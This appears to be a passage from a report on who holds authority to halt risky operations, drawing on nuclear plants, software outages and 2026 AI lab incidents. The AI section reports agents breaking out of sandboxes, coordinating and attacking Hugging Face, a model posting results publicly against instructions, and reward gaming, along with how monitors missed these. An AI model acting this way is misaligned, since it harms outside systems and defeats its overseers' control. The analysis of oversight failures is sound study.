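TVA's own rules required the control room to "Stop when unsure" and not to let production override safety. The shift manager told NRC investigators in December 2015 that nobody had raised concerns, that he had believed the backup drain would work, and that nobody outside the control room had influenced his decision.

He gave a different account in emails and in later interviews with people outside the NRC, indicating that he had been talked into going ahead and that senior management had really made the decision. In some of those interviews, he said that he had no idea at the time whether the backup would work and suspected it would not. He also admitted knowing that his operators did not want to proceed.

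His early denial is harder to believe than his second account, because it contradicts his emails and the other operators, who said they had warned him. He sent some of those emails before the NRC interviewed him. The second account could still be an excuse, since it moves the blame to his managers.

If the later account is true, he noticed the problem in time and doubted the plan, but went along with it. The NRC found that neither the outage centre's staff nor the operators had the knowledge, training or written guidance to be sure the plan would work. Pressure or fear of blame therefore explains his decision better than respect for superior knowledge.

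The operators, by contrast, told the shift manager about their doubts and then carried out his instruction, much as Davidson deferred to Sandlin on Claymore. The rule to stop when unsure applied to the whole control room team, but the person in charge had already decided.

### Who has to prove what

The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2020) states in its covering letter that numerous operators had reported that senior managers expected them to show that an operation was unsafe, or that a procedure prohibited it, before they could stop or delay it. Under INPO's doctrine, by contrast, doubt alone should be enough to stop. The NRC attributed the problem with managers' expectations directly to the site vice president and plant manager of the time.

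Having to prove danger delays a halt even if nobody threatens the operator. In the invented example from the theory section, fear of blame made the operator halt about ten minutes later than the company would want. An operator who must first show that danger is 95% likely would halt nearly 22 minutes late.

At Watts Bar, the operators may have had no way to prove in advance that the backup drain could not control the water level under those conditions. Nobody had checked whether it could, and the clearest proof came only when the water rose after they had gone ahead.

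The managers' expectation also created an authority gap. The rulebook still gave operators the right to stop when unsure, but in practice they could stop only when they could win an argument for doing so.

### The 2016 letter and TVA's reply

In March 2016, before it had finished investigating the startup, the NRC sent TVA a letter titled *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns*. The letter concluded that operators at Watts Bar did not feel free to raise safety concerns because they feared retaliation. It also reported evidence of "undue influence and direction of licensed operators" from outside the control room. The agency worried that managers were undermining the senior operators legally responsible for running the reactor. At that point, it had not identified any serious safety violations.

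TVA's *Response to NRC Letter Concerning a Chilled Work Environment* (2016) largely accepted the NRC's criticism. Two teams that TVA appointed before the letter arrived had already found that some operations staff feared retaliation. The finding is more credible because TVA agreed with it despite having an interest in denying it.

Most of TVA's immediate remedies concerned authority and blame. It moved the site vice president to a planning role and appointed a new one. It told the operators and the outage centre that the control room had the final say over plant operations. It planned a review board to check whether proposed disciplinary action might discourage people from speaking up. It also planned monthly surveys of a tenth of the operations staff for a year, asking whether they would raise concerns and whether outsiders were influencing their decisions.

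TVA had also questioned every shift manager in January 2016 about conservative decision-making and the authority to stop when unsure. The NRC's *Summary of Resolution of Apparent Violations* lists the site vice president and plant manager among the people who ran these sessions. The NRC later blamed the problem on whoever held those two posts in late 2015 and early 2016. Some of the people who questioned the shift managers about their authority to stop may therefore have been the same people who had discouraged them from using it.

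TVA also took steps to improve understanding. It wrote a case study of the startup for operators, outage staff and senior managers, and changed its procedures to take better account of equipment under repair. It planned to examine whether operators had too much work, which could have left them less time to check a doubtful plan.

TVA introduced so many remedies at once that it is difficult to tell which ones worked. By December 2019, NRC inspectors were reporting continued progress, but they measured the working environment, not how quickly crews stopped.

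### Is "stop when unsure" a legal duty?

In November 2020, the NRC formally found that control room staff had failed to stop when unsure and had let production override safety. TVA admitted that its staff had not acted conservatively but denied that they had broken a rule. It argued that this part of its rulebook contained guidelines based on the NRC's policy statement on safety culture, which the agency could not enforce. TVA said the wording was subjective, so treating it as law would be a "sea change".

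The NRC rejected this in July 2021. It reasoned in its *Evaluation of Violations After TVA Response* that the rulebook covers activities that affect quality, so Appendix B requires staff to follow it, including the section on conservative decision-making.

TVA had a point about the wording. A crew can check whether it started a pump before opening a drain, but "unsure" has no measurable limit, and an inspector who knows that the water rose may overestimate how unsure the crew should have been. A company that fears such findings might also write vaguer procedures. But the NRC's reading lets a shift manager under pressure reply that the law forbids him to continue, which is easier than saying that he disagrees with his bosses.

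The NRC (2020) announced fines of more than $900,000 and cited two managers and a plant operator individually. After TVA replied, the NRC's *Revised Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2021) upheld all five violations but withdrew most of the total fine.

| What the NRC found | Fine proposed in 2020 | Fine in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| The crew did not stop when unsure | None | None |
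| The crew reopened the drain incorrectly and did not log the event | $300,000 | None |
| The shift manager gave investigators inaccurate information | $303,471 | $303,471 |
| A manager changed a startup procedure without the required review | $300,000 | None |

TVA's only remaining fine was for what the shift manager told investigators, not for the failure to stop. The company's schedule still gave it a financial reason to continue, with no NRC fine to offset it.

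The NRC cited two on-duty operators for violating the terms of their own licences by failing to stop, although it did not consider the failure wilful. Most people who miss a stop without causing harm hear nothing more about it. A citation raises M for such cases, so operators who know about this one may stop sooner. They may also be more reluctant to write down their doubts, since an inspector could use the record to help show that they had been unsure.

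### How far inspection records can be trusted

The Watts Bar crew did not log the rise in water level or their response to it. The NRC complained that neither it nor TVA could reconstruct the events from the logs. Nobody can therefore tell how much of the 80 minutes the crew spent noticing the rise, understanding it, deciding what to do and doing it. They may have seen the rise immediately and hoped it would stop, or spent most of the time working out how to reverse it. The evidence of reluctance concerns the decision to go ahead, before the water began to rise.

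The NRC also changed its mind about intent. In March 2020, it listed 12 apparent violations and thought 11 of them might involve deliberate misconduct. By July 2021, it considered only the shift manager's inaccurate statements wilful. The rest of its account held up better because TVA admitted most of the basic facts about the startup, though it disputed the motives and the law.

A bigger problem is how cases get into the records. The NRC began reviewing the working environment at Watts Bar after receiving information from inspections and allegations. TVA was already under an NRC order to deal with similar problems at its three nuclear plants. Inspectors have much less to investigate at a plant where crews stop without any argument.

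Inspection records can greatly overstate how often crews fail to stop when they have serious doubts. Suppose crews have such doubts during 100 startups, stop in 90 of them and carry on in 10. The NRC learns about four of the 10 because somebody complains, but about only one of the 90. Missed stops then make up 80% of the cases in its files, although crews carried on in only 10% of the startups.

Inspection records are therefore a poor guide to how often operators fail to stop. They are better evidence of how such failures can happen, because inspectors can compare emails, procedures and interviews with several people who were present. At Watts Bar, these sources consistently show that operators expressed doubts before the danger appeared. No such warning is on record from FirstEnergy's control room in Ohio. The Watts Bar operators already had a written right to stop, but they needed managers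 who would accept their doubts as sufficient reason to use it.

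## Outage reports from software services

Engineers can usually undo a software change within minutes, and put it back just as fast if undoing it was a mistake. A false stop therefore causes them far less trouble than it causes a reactor crew, and some companies give the engineer on duty a very broad right to halt. GitLab, which hosts other firms' code, sets out this right in *Incident Roles*. When the cause of an outage is uncertain, the engineer first checks whether any recent change can be reversed. The engineer may always reverse a recently changed feature switch "without asking for permission and without hesitation". A recent change and an unexplained fault are enough to act on at GitLab, whereas the operators at Watts Bar had to show that a step was dangerous before they could stop.

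### Incident command

Software companies borrowed their emergency procedures from the fire services. Google bases its system on the Incident Command System, which its *incident management guide* describes as a US standard for emergencies such as wildfires and earthquakes. The incident commander oversees an operations lead, who runs the technical work, and a communications lead, who keeps everyone else informed so the engineers don't have to answer executives' questions while they work.

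Emergency services sometimes put a junior person in charge of a senior one. FEMA, the US federal emergency agency, states in *Incident Commander* that a lower-ranking but more qualified person may take command, and receives the authority along with the job. PagerDuty, which makes software for alerting engineers, also lets an intern who knows enough be the commander, and its own *Incident Commander* makes the commander's decisions final. Since no commander understands every part of a large system, PagerDuty's *Different Roles* adds a deputy, a scribe who keeps notes, and experts on particular components.

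However, the commander's rank lasts only as long as the incident. If an intern overrules a vice president while in command, the vice president may later have a say in whether the company offers the intern a job. The rule lets commanders act without waiting for permission, but their fear of blame will depend on what happened to earlier commanders who made the wrong decision.

Google says the incident commander's most important duty is to keep a live incident document. Several people should be able to edit it at once, and it should not run on the software they are trying to repair. Google's *Incident Response* also advises engineers to declare incidents "early and often". Declaring an incident brings people together without shutting anything down, so it gives an unsure engineer an option between halting the service and doing nothing.

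### How a rollback works

Engineers begin a rollback by noting when the errors started and looking for changes made shortly before. They hold back other releases so that nobody else changes the system while they work. They then check that the old version can still run and send it to a few servers. If the error rate there falls, they send it to the rest. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how engineers respond to software incidents, counts a response as complete only once the responders have verified that the fix worked.

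The usual advice is to restore the service first and look for the cause afterwards. To roll back, engineers need to know which change came before the trouble, but not why it caused trouble. Suppose that a rollback takes 5 minutes, while finding and repairing the fault takes 45. If there is a 60% chance that a recent change is to blame, trying the rollback first ends the outage in 23 minutes on average (5 + 0.4 × 45). With r for the length of the rollback and d for the time needed to diagnose and repair the fault, rolling back first is quicker whenever

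chance that the rollback works > r/d

In this invented example, the chance has to be above 5/45, or 11%.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that rollbacks made up 15.2% of remedies. Engineers went back to earlier code in 8.9% of cases and to an earlier configuration in 6.3%. In another 13.0%, they repaired the configuration without going back, for example by disabling a feature or raising a limit. Rolling back at every alarm would save very little time if it worked in only 15.2% of incidents. A rollback is much more likely to work when somebody changed the system minutes before the errors began, which is why GitLab's engineers look for recent changes first.

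### When going back is unsafe

Some rollbacks cause damage of their own. For example, a new version of a shop's website might store each price together with its currency, while the old version expects a plain number. If engineers bring back the old version, it will not be able to read the prices in the database. They could also restore last night's copy of the database, but they would then lose every order placed since. And if the program that prints invoices has already switched to the new format, rolling back the website will break the invoices.

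*Failures and Fixes* describes a responder who started a rollback and then abandoned it. Bad data left in a cache, a temporary store that speeds up a service, made the previous version look defective too, and the responder was not confident enough to ignore the errors and finish. Nobody had refused permission. The responder failed to stop the faulty version because the errors were misleading, although a bolder engineer might have completed the rollback.

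A rollback also removes every other change in the same release. In one incident in the study, engineers could roll back easily because the release contained a single change, which had increased the rate of logging. The decision would have been harder if the release had contained many other changes. A company that releases changes one at a time therefore lowers C, the cost of a halt, and its engineers can act on weaker evidence.

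### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. Its outage on 18 November 2025 was the company's worst since 2019, according to its chief executive's detailed account, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025).

At 11:05, Cloudflare engineers changed who could see certain tables in a database. A routine query then began to return duplicate rows, and a file built from that query doubled in size. The file lists the traits that Cloudflare's software uses to recognise automated visitors. The software normally used about 60 traits and had room for 200. When the file exceeded that limit, the software crashed.

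The symptoms misled the engineers into suspecting an attack. The system built a new file every five minutes, and at first only part of the database had received the change, so some files were good and others bad. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also happened to go down. Like the telephone recordings from Ohio, the engineers' chat messages show what they thought at the time.

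The engineers acted before they had a full explanation. They tried redirecting traffic and limiting accounts, and at 13:05 they routed two services around the failing software. This reduced the damage half an hour before they were confident of the cause. Anyone looking through recent changes could have found the database change of 11:05, but few people would expect a change in database permissions to crash the software that carries web traffic.

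By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the file had caused the outage, and several groups worked on different repairs at once. Restoring an old file was the fastest. At 14:24 they stopped the system from producing new files and confirmed that the service recovered with the old one. They then sent the old file to the whole network and forced the traffic software to restart. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, but customers who had been locked out all tried to log in together and overloaded the site's control panel. The last services recovered at 17:06.

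### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare's engineers caused another outage by using a control meant for switching things off, according to an account the company published the same day (Cloudflare, 2025). To protect customers against a newly disclosed weakness in React, a widely used set of tools for building websites, the company had to let its firewall inspect larger requests. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, and nobody needed it just then, so the engineers turned it off.

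Cloudflare's engineers used a killswitch, which quickly disables a misbehaving firewall rule. They had used it several times in past incidents, and they followed the written procedure. But nobody had ever applied it to this type of rule, which runs another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, then looked for the results it would have produced and returned errors to visitors when it found none. The fault had been in the code for years. Customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic lost service for 25 minutes.

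Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the engineers as "burned by a system designed to improve reliability". Cloudflare's killswitch disabled the rule, but doing so caused the outage. At Salem in 1983, by contrast, the equipment for halting the reactor failed.

A killswitch has to act everywhere at once, which makes this danger hard to remove. Cloudflare was sending out the larger request size gradually, so that a fault would show up on a few servers first. The order to disable the testing tool went through a different system, which reaches every server within seconds. The same speed later helped the reversal restore all traffic in about a minute.

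Both outages can be roughly divided into the four intervals using the company's own timelines. The November outage is counted here until the main recovery at 14:30.

| Interval | 18 November | 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 3 min | 3 min |
| Understanding | 126 min | 21 min, including deciding |
| Deciding | None recorded | Not separable from understanding |
| Carrying out | 53 min | 1 min |
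| Total | 182 min | 25 min |

In the November outage, engineers spent more than two-thirds of the time working out what was wrong, and there is no sign that anyone waited for permission. The boundary at 13:37 is uncertain, though, because the timeline also lists the identification of the faulty file under 14:24. Engineers may have spent some of the 53 minutes still working out the problem.

The December account is more consistent with hesitation. Cloudflare says that it identified the problem "shortly after the change was applied", but it did not begin reversing the change until 09:11, 21 minutes after the alert. If the engineers found the cause within five minutes of the alert, they knew it for about a quarter of an hour before they began the reversal. Cloudflare doesn't explain the delay, but the engineers may have been checking that the reversal would not cause a third problem, or waiting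 for approval.

After the November outage, Prince promised improvements that included more global killswitches. After the December outage, Cloudflare stopped all changes to its network until it had better ways to reverse them. Its plan, "Code Orange: Fail Small" (Cloudflare, 2025), gave this work priority over everything else. But a freeze can delay changes that protect customers, such as the attempt to guard against a known weakness that led to the December outage.

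### Nasdaq and the Facebook shares, May 2012

Nobody in either Cloudflare outage is on record as wanting to leave the fault in place. On 18 May 2012, executives at the Nasdaq stock exchange discussed whether to halt a service they knew was faulty, and kept it running.

When Facebook first sold shares to the public, Nasdaq used its usual automatic auction to start trading, in which software finds the price at which the most shares will change hands. Investors could cancel orders up to the last moment, so the software checked its result against the current orders and recalculated if anyone had cancelled. The SEC, the US securities regulator, explains in its order against Nasdaq that the second calculation took account of only the first cancellation. This usually did not matter, because each calculation took a millisecond or two and the software soon caught up, according to passages of the order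 in Courthouse News. But Nasdaq had tested the auction with 40,000 orders, and that morning it received more than 496,000. Cancellations kept arriving, and the software was stuck in a loop of recalculating.

| Time | What happened | What Nasdaq's executives did |
|---|---|---|
| 11:05 | The auction fails to finish | Hold an emergency conference call, code-named "Code Blue" |
| 11:30 | Trading starts on a backup system without the check | Choose not to delay the start any further |
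| About 11:35 | Brokers are not receiving confirmations of their trades | Discuss a halt and decide against it |
| 12:00 | The head of a large broker asks whether Nasdaq should halt | Let trading continue |
| 13:50 | About 13,000 stuck orders enter the market, and the price drops 93 cents | Begin sending confirmations |

The decision to start at 11:30 came mainly from a misunderstanding. According to the law firm Seward & Kissel's summary of the order, Nasdaq's engineers knew that the check was blocking the auction but not why. They proposed removing the check and switching to a backup. The executives expected this to let through a few orders that investors had cancelled, and planned for Nasdaq to take the other side of those trades. They did not know that the loop had left the auction 19 minutes behind. A status check would have revealed the delay, but nobody ran one. The auction missed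 more than 38,000 orders, and about 30,000 of them stayed stuck for over two hours.

The SEC (2013) fined Nasdaq $10 million, then the largest penalty ever against an exchange, and criticised it for starting trading before it understood the root cause. Nasdaq settled without admitting or denying the findings. But the executives would also have broken a rule by waiting. Investors later sued the exchange, and in *In re Facebook, Inc., IPO Securities and Derivative Litigation*, Judge Sweet (2013) noted that the SEC also faulted Nasdaq for not starting trading as soon as the pre-trading period ended.

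Five minutes after the start, the executives had learned of a gap of 6.3 million shares between the expected and actual volume, faulty price feeds, and brokers who had no confirmations. They decided against a halt because they expected to solve the problems within minutes and saw no "extraordinary market activity", the condition in Nasdaq's rule for halting.

Nasdaq's executives may not have thought they had the authority to halt trading. Sweet quotes the SEC's finding that the executive in charge of transactions concluded that the rule did not allow a halt. But in Sweet's account, the rule also allows one when the exchange considers it necessary to protect investors and the public interest. The fact that brokers could not tell how many shares they owned might have justified a halt on those grounds. The SEC did not find that the decision to keep trading broke any law, so the executives' narrow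 reading may have been correct, or at least defensible.

The noon request is better evidence of reluctance. The broker wanted a pause so that firms could work out what they held. By then half an hour had passed without the quick repair that had justified waiting, yet the executives did not reconsider. They may have believed each time that the next attempt would work, so each short wait seemed reasonable even though the waits added up to more than two hours.

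Nasdaq also had commercial reasons to keep trading open. It had competed hard with the New York Stock Exchange for the Facebook offering, the largest in its history. *Tales From The Hoodie* (2013), a critical commentary by the trading firm Themis Trading, argues that a halt would have embarrassed Nasdaq and cost it profits. That is an inference from the exchange's interests. When the SEC announced the fine, its officials blamed poor design and hasty decisions, and did not claim that anyone had kept trading open for profit.

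The exchange would also have borne little of the loss directly. Themis Trading cites estimates that brokers lost more than $350 million, but Nasdaq's rules at the time capped its compensation at $500,000 a month for all members combined. The SEC later approved raising the cap to $62 million for this event alone. If the exchange had considered only what it would owe its members, it would have had almost no reason to halt, though possible damage to its reputation and the risk of a fine were reasons to do so.

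A halt would have hurt some investors too, because anyone trying to sell the falling shares would have had to wait. Nasdaq also could not roll back the morning's trading the way an engineer rolls back a file, because cancelling a trade would have helped one investor and hurt another.

Sweet ruled that investors could not sue over the decision to keep trading, because halting a market is a regulatory task and exchanges are immune from lawsuits over such tasks. He let their claims about the design and testing of the software proceed. Because Nasdaq's immunity covers both decisions to halt and decisions not to halt, it removes lawsuits from both F and M and gives executives no added reason to halt. The legal shield that investigators recommended after the 2003 blackout, by contrast, lowers only F.

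### Studies that leave out the decision

Researchers usually divide a software incident into stages that resemble the four intervals but omit deciding. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) lists detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation. Detection corresponds to noticing, and mitigation to carrying out. Triage, in which engineers judge how serious the problem is and pass it to the right team, belongs mostly to understanding, as does diagnosis. If an engineer finds the cause and then spends ten minutes worrying about whether to act, that time will count as diagnosis or mitigation.

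In this sequence, mitigation also follows from the root cause. The usual advice is to reduce the damage before finding the root cause, as Cloudflare's engineers did in November.

Other studies measure only the total time. *FixItFlow* (2026), a study of incidents at Microsoft, measures from detection to resolution. It covers only the two most severe classes, which go to an on-call engineer immediately, and excludes incidents that were resolved automatically. Its analysis supports the common belief that engineers resolve incidents faster when they have a good troubleshooting guide. A guide can shorten the delay by explaining the fault or by giving a nervous engineer an official instruction to point to, and the total time doesn't separate these two effects.

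Rollback is not the most common remedy in every collection of incidents. *Failures and Fixes* found that adding capacity helped to resolve four incidents in its first phase and rollback helped in three. In its second phase, adding capacity helped in three and rollback in two. When a service is overloaded, there may be no harmful change to undo, in which case the authority to roll back is of little use.

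### What companies publish

Companies choose which outages to explain in public. They face pressure to explain one that millions of people noticed, but little pressure to write about a rollback that worked in two minutes. Published reports therefore overrepresent slow halts, much as inspection files overrepresent crews that carried on despite their doubts.

The reports are also apologies to customers, and they are written quickly. Prince's report gives both 11:20 and 11:28 as the start of the November outage. Cloudflare's later plan says the outage lasted about two hours and ten minutes, although the original timeline shows three hours between the first errors and the main recovery. An error that large could remove a whole interval from the timeline or add one that never happened.

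Hesitation is even less likely to appear in an outage report. A company has little to gain from telling its customers that an engineer knew the cause and was afraid to act, and the engineer has little reason to tell the company. The executives' discussion of a halt at Nasdaq is on record because a regulator investigated it.

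## Incident reports from AI developers in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported that an alert on 27 June had led its staff to AI agents behaving suspiciously in an internal test. (An agent is an AI model that can operate a computer and take many steps without a person directing each one.) The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Two weeks later, agents in a later round of the same test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

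### What OpenAI's staff knew

The test measured how well AI models could hack software. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other, and switched off some of the safeguards in the versions its customers use. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives times for most of the events, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company handled the early warnings.

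| Date | What OpenAI's staff could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who respond in July do not know what this means |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the test and the message board | On-call staff advise that stopping is not required |
| 5 July | Agents have knocked out an internal service and had administrator control of it | Take the service offline and rebuild it |
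| 7 July | | Resume the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | No alert on record while agents attack Hugging Face | Tests continue |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | Ask, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data is affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | An alert shows unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Investigate |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | The investigation points to the test | Begin stopping the active runs |
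| 20 July | Stolen credentials match those Hugging Face lost | Tell Hugging Face and block the test |

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days to examine the agents' behaviour independently. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR does not know why so many ended then, but OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack, so it seems to have stopped without anyone ordering a halt.

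### Where the delay lay

Agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. OpenAI's alert came eight days and seven hours later, and its staff began stopping the test five and a half hours after the alert. About 97% of the delay, measured from the start of the break-in, passed before the alert. OpenAI had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but they did not cover these tests. The company estimates that its newer monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

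The five and a half hours on 19 July also mattered, because by 14:43 agents had read 956 stored secrets, including keys and login details, and they then took control of a research cluster. OpenAI's timeline does not show how much of this time its staff spent understanding the alert and how much they spent deciding what to do.

The response to the June warning is harder to explain, because the responders had already connected the alert to the test and found the message board. They knew far more than FirstEnergy's operators did in the first half-hour of the Ohio failure. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to let the test continue. The responders may have thought that agents behaving like hackers in a hacking test showed the test was working, which would fit Woods's point that people easily explain away early signs of trouble. Stopping the test would also have caused little disruption, since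 no customer depended on it. Misunderstanding is therefore a more likely explanation than fear of stopping the test unnecessarily, though staff could still have expected researchers to object to losing their results.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. A halt on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, which came from runs that started after 7 July. The decision to resume testing may have mattered more. The responders had just found that agents had controlled an internal service, but they did not know the significance of what another team had seen in May. On Piper Alpha, the night shift likewise restarted a pump without knowing about work recorded on another permit.

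Only OpenAI has described how its staff made these decisions. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, and the company could remove non-public information from METR's report before publication.

### Who could stop the test

OpenAI does not say in its reports who had halt authority on 27 June or 19 July. The on-call staff "advised" on stopping, which suggests that someone else would have made the decision. OpenAI has since promised to "clarify decision rights" for pausing or ending activity when models misbehave, and to make clear who may approve a restart. It would have had less reason to promise this if its rules had already been clear, so there was probably a gap in authority.

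It is less clear that the gap caused any delay. Nobody is on record as asking for a halt and being refused, and OpenAI does not mention responders waiting for permission on 19 July.

OpenAI was also slow to carry out the halt. It had blocked new runs of the test by 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible. On 29 July, it found and shut down another version. It is now building tools to halt every test of a given type at once.

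### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams for the most serious alerts. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

This rule reverses the burden of proof that operators faced at Watts Bar. If it had applied on 19 July, and the teams had received the alert immediately, they would have had to pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. The rule might also have changed the June decision. The responders could hardly have called that alert false, because the agents were using systems in ways nobody had approved.

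The rule names three teams but does not specify which of them decides if they disagree. As in the volunteer's dilemma, each team could wait for another to act. According to OpenAI's technical report, paged responders have "the option to end the relevant experiments", which suggests that one person may be enough, but an option does not oblige anyone to act. The company also plans to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

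OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that pauses a model during internal use and alerts the employee using it. That employee can let the model continue after deciding that the alarm was false, even though they may also be the person who wants the work finished. This rule is looser than the one offshore, where the person with ultimate work authority must approve a restart.

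The EU's AI Act addresses similar questions for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to halt it safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, the articles address both explanations for delay. The EU has postponed these duties, and they would probably not have covered an internal test of an unreleased model.

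### Anthropic's incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, responded by reviewing 141,006 past test runs. On 30 July, it reported three incidents it had not found before, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The incidents happened in a test environment run by another company, where someone had left internet access open by mistake.

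The authority to halt a test could not have helped while nobody knew the models were on the internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it checked only a sample of the records afterwards. It had paid least attention to tests run by outsiders. Anthropic now asks these testers to use a monitor that ends the run and alerts a person if a model goes beyond what the test allows.

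Anthropic trains models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. A badly designed task can reward cheating, so automated monitors flag suspect tasks for human review. Some reviewers wrongly dismissed valid flags as false alarms, so the flawed tasks stayed in training longer. By spring 2026, the company was producing tasks faster than it could check them. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Reviewers should then miss fewer flawed tasks, but they may also hold up more harmless ones.

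Anthropic also found a training problem early enough to reverse it. In February, staff noticed signs that a model called Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards. They went back to a version saved before the behaviour appeared and discarded three days of training. As with a software rollback, the saved version let the company halt without abandoning the whole run.

### The halts that companies ordered

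Both companies paused some work in 2026. Most of these pauses covered particular models or kinds of work, and neither company stopped all AI development.

| Company and time | What it halted | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to the tasks used in training | About a month |
| OpenAI, before July | Internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods | Not stated; limited access returned several weeks before 20 July |
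| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack | Research runs of advanced models that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Varied; OpenAI reviewed each kind of work separately |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, after its incidents | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Not stated; resumed by 31 August |
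| Anthropic, after its incidents | Its own cybersecurity tests of those models | "Briefly" |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training tasks | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August |

Anthropic told Axios that it used the training pauses to add live monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs after restarting the large one.

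OpenAI's earlier pause shows why close observation helps. Staff were using the long-running model in a limited trial and saw it get round restrictions that their tests had not covered. Once, it posted results on a public website after being told to share them only on the company's internal chat. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other researchers had already seen the method and used it. The company published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack.

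The companies' announcements do not name who ordered any of these halts. The closest published answer is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for managing severe risks. A group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and senior management can accept or reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees the process. The advisory group is therefore more like a safety adviser than a reactor operator, who can shut down the reactor without persuading anyone.

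The framework did affect another halt in August, because it requires extra safeguards during development for any model whose abilities reach its "Critical" level. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Much of this work was still paused on 18 August. OpenAI acted before it was sure, much as nuclear operators are expected to do under their industry's principle of conservative decision-making. It had a written threshold to apply and several weeks' warning from the Hugging Face attack, whereas the responders in June had to judge an unfamiliar problem during a shift.

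### A right to stop and a pledge to pause

An employee with halt authority can end a single run within minutes. A pledge to pause applies if a company's models become too dangerous for its safeguards, and senior managers decide whether to keep it. A company can let every engineer stop a run and still refuse to delay its next model, or it can pledge to pause without telling the staff on call at night whether they may stop anything.

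In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety rules, what had appeared to be a commitment to pause development under some conditions, whatever its competitors did. The employee who led the rewrite argued that some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work, and preferred public safety plans, risk reports and outside review. He also pointed out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

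One objection is that a company most needs a binding pledge when competitors are pressing ahead, because pausing then costs it the most. In an invented example, a pause costs a company 100 million in delayed work and another 300 million in customers who leave for its rivals. If the rivals also pause, the second cost disappears, and the company's threshold for halting, C/L, falls by three quarters. Anthropic's support for a verifiable system of industry-wide pacing fits this reasoning, because such a system would reduce the advantage a pause gives to companies that keep going.

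The summer's pauses show that developers will sometimes stop work without an industry-wide agreement. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the company's pause a positive sign. She argued that companies should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than fix the length of a pause in advance. Axios cautioned that nothing guarantees they will take enough time. The pauses also came soon after embarrassing incidents, when Woods would expect a company to be most willing to give up production for safety. Pausing would be harder if a warning came after a quiet year, with a rival about to release a stronger model.

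## Counts of how often people stop

Car makers and nuclear regulators count stops, including the ordinary ones that rarely appear in accident reports and inspection files.

A count on its own can still mislead. Suppose two plants each record ten stops in a month. At the first, twelve problems called for a stop and the workers stopped for ten of them. At the second, a hundred problems called for a stop and the workers also stopped for ten. The records look identical, although workers at the first plant acted on 83% of the problems and those at the second on 10%. False stops add to the confusion. If N problems call for a stop, and the workers act on a share s of them and also make f false stops, the record will show a total of

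sN + f

The total number of stops is not enough to work out how often workers stop when a problem calls for it. The total may fall from one year to the next because the plant repaired its machines and had fewer such problems, or because managers started punishing people who stop, so workers stopped for a smaller share of them. To find that share, somebody has to decide which problems called for a stop without looking at what the workers did.

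### How the andon cord works

Each worker on a Toyota assembly line has a fixed time to finish a job before the next car arrives. Miller's *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?* quotes the website of Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, where workers had 55 seconds. They pulled an overhead andon cord if they saw a defect, had a problem with a part, fell behind or needed help for any other reason.

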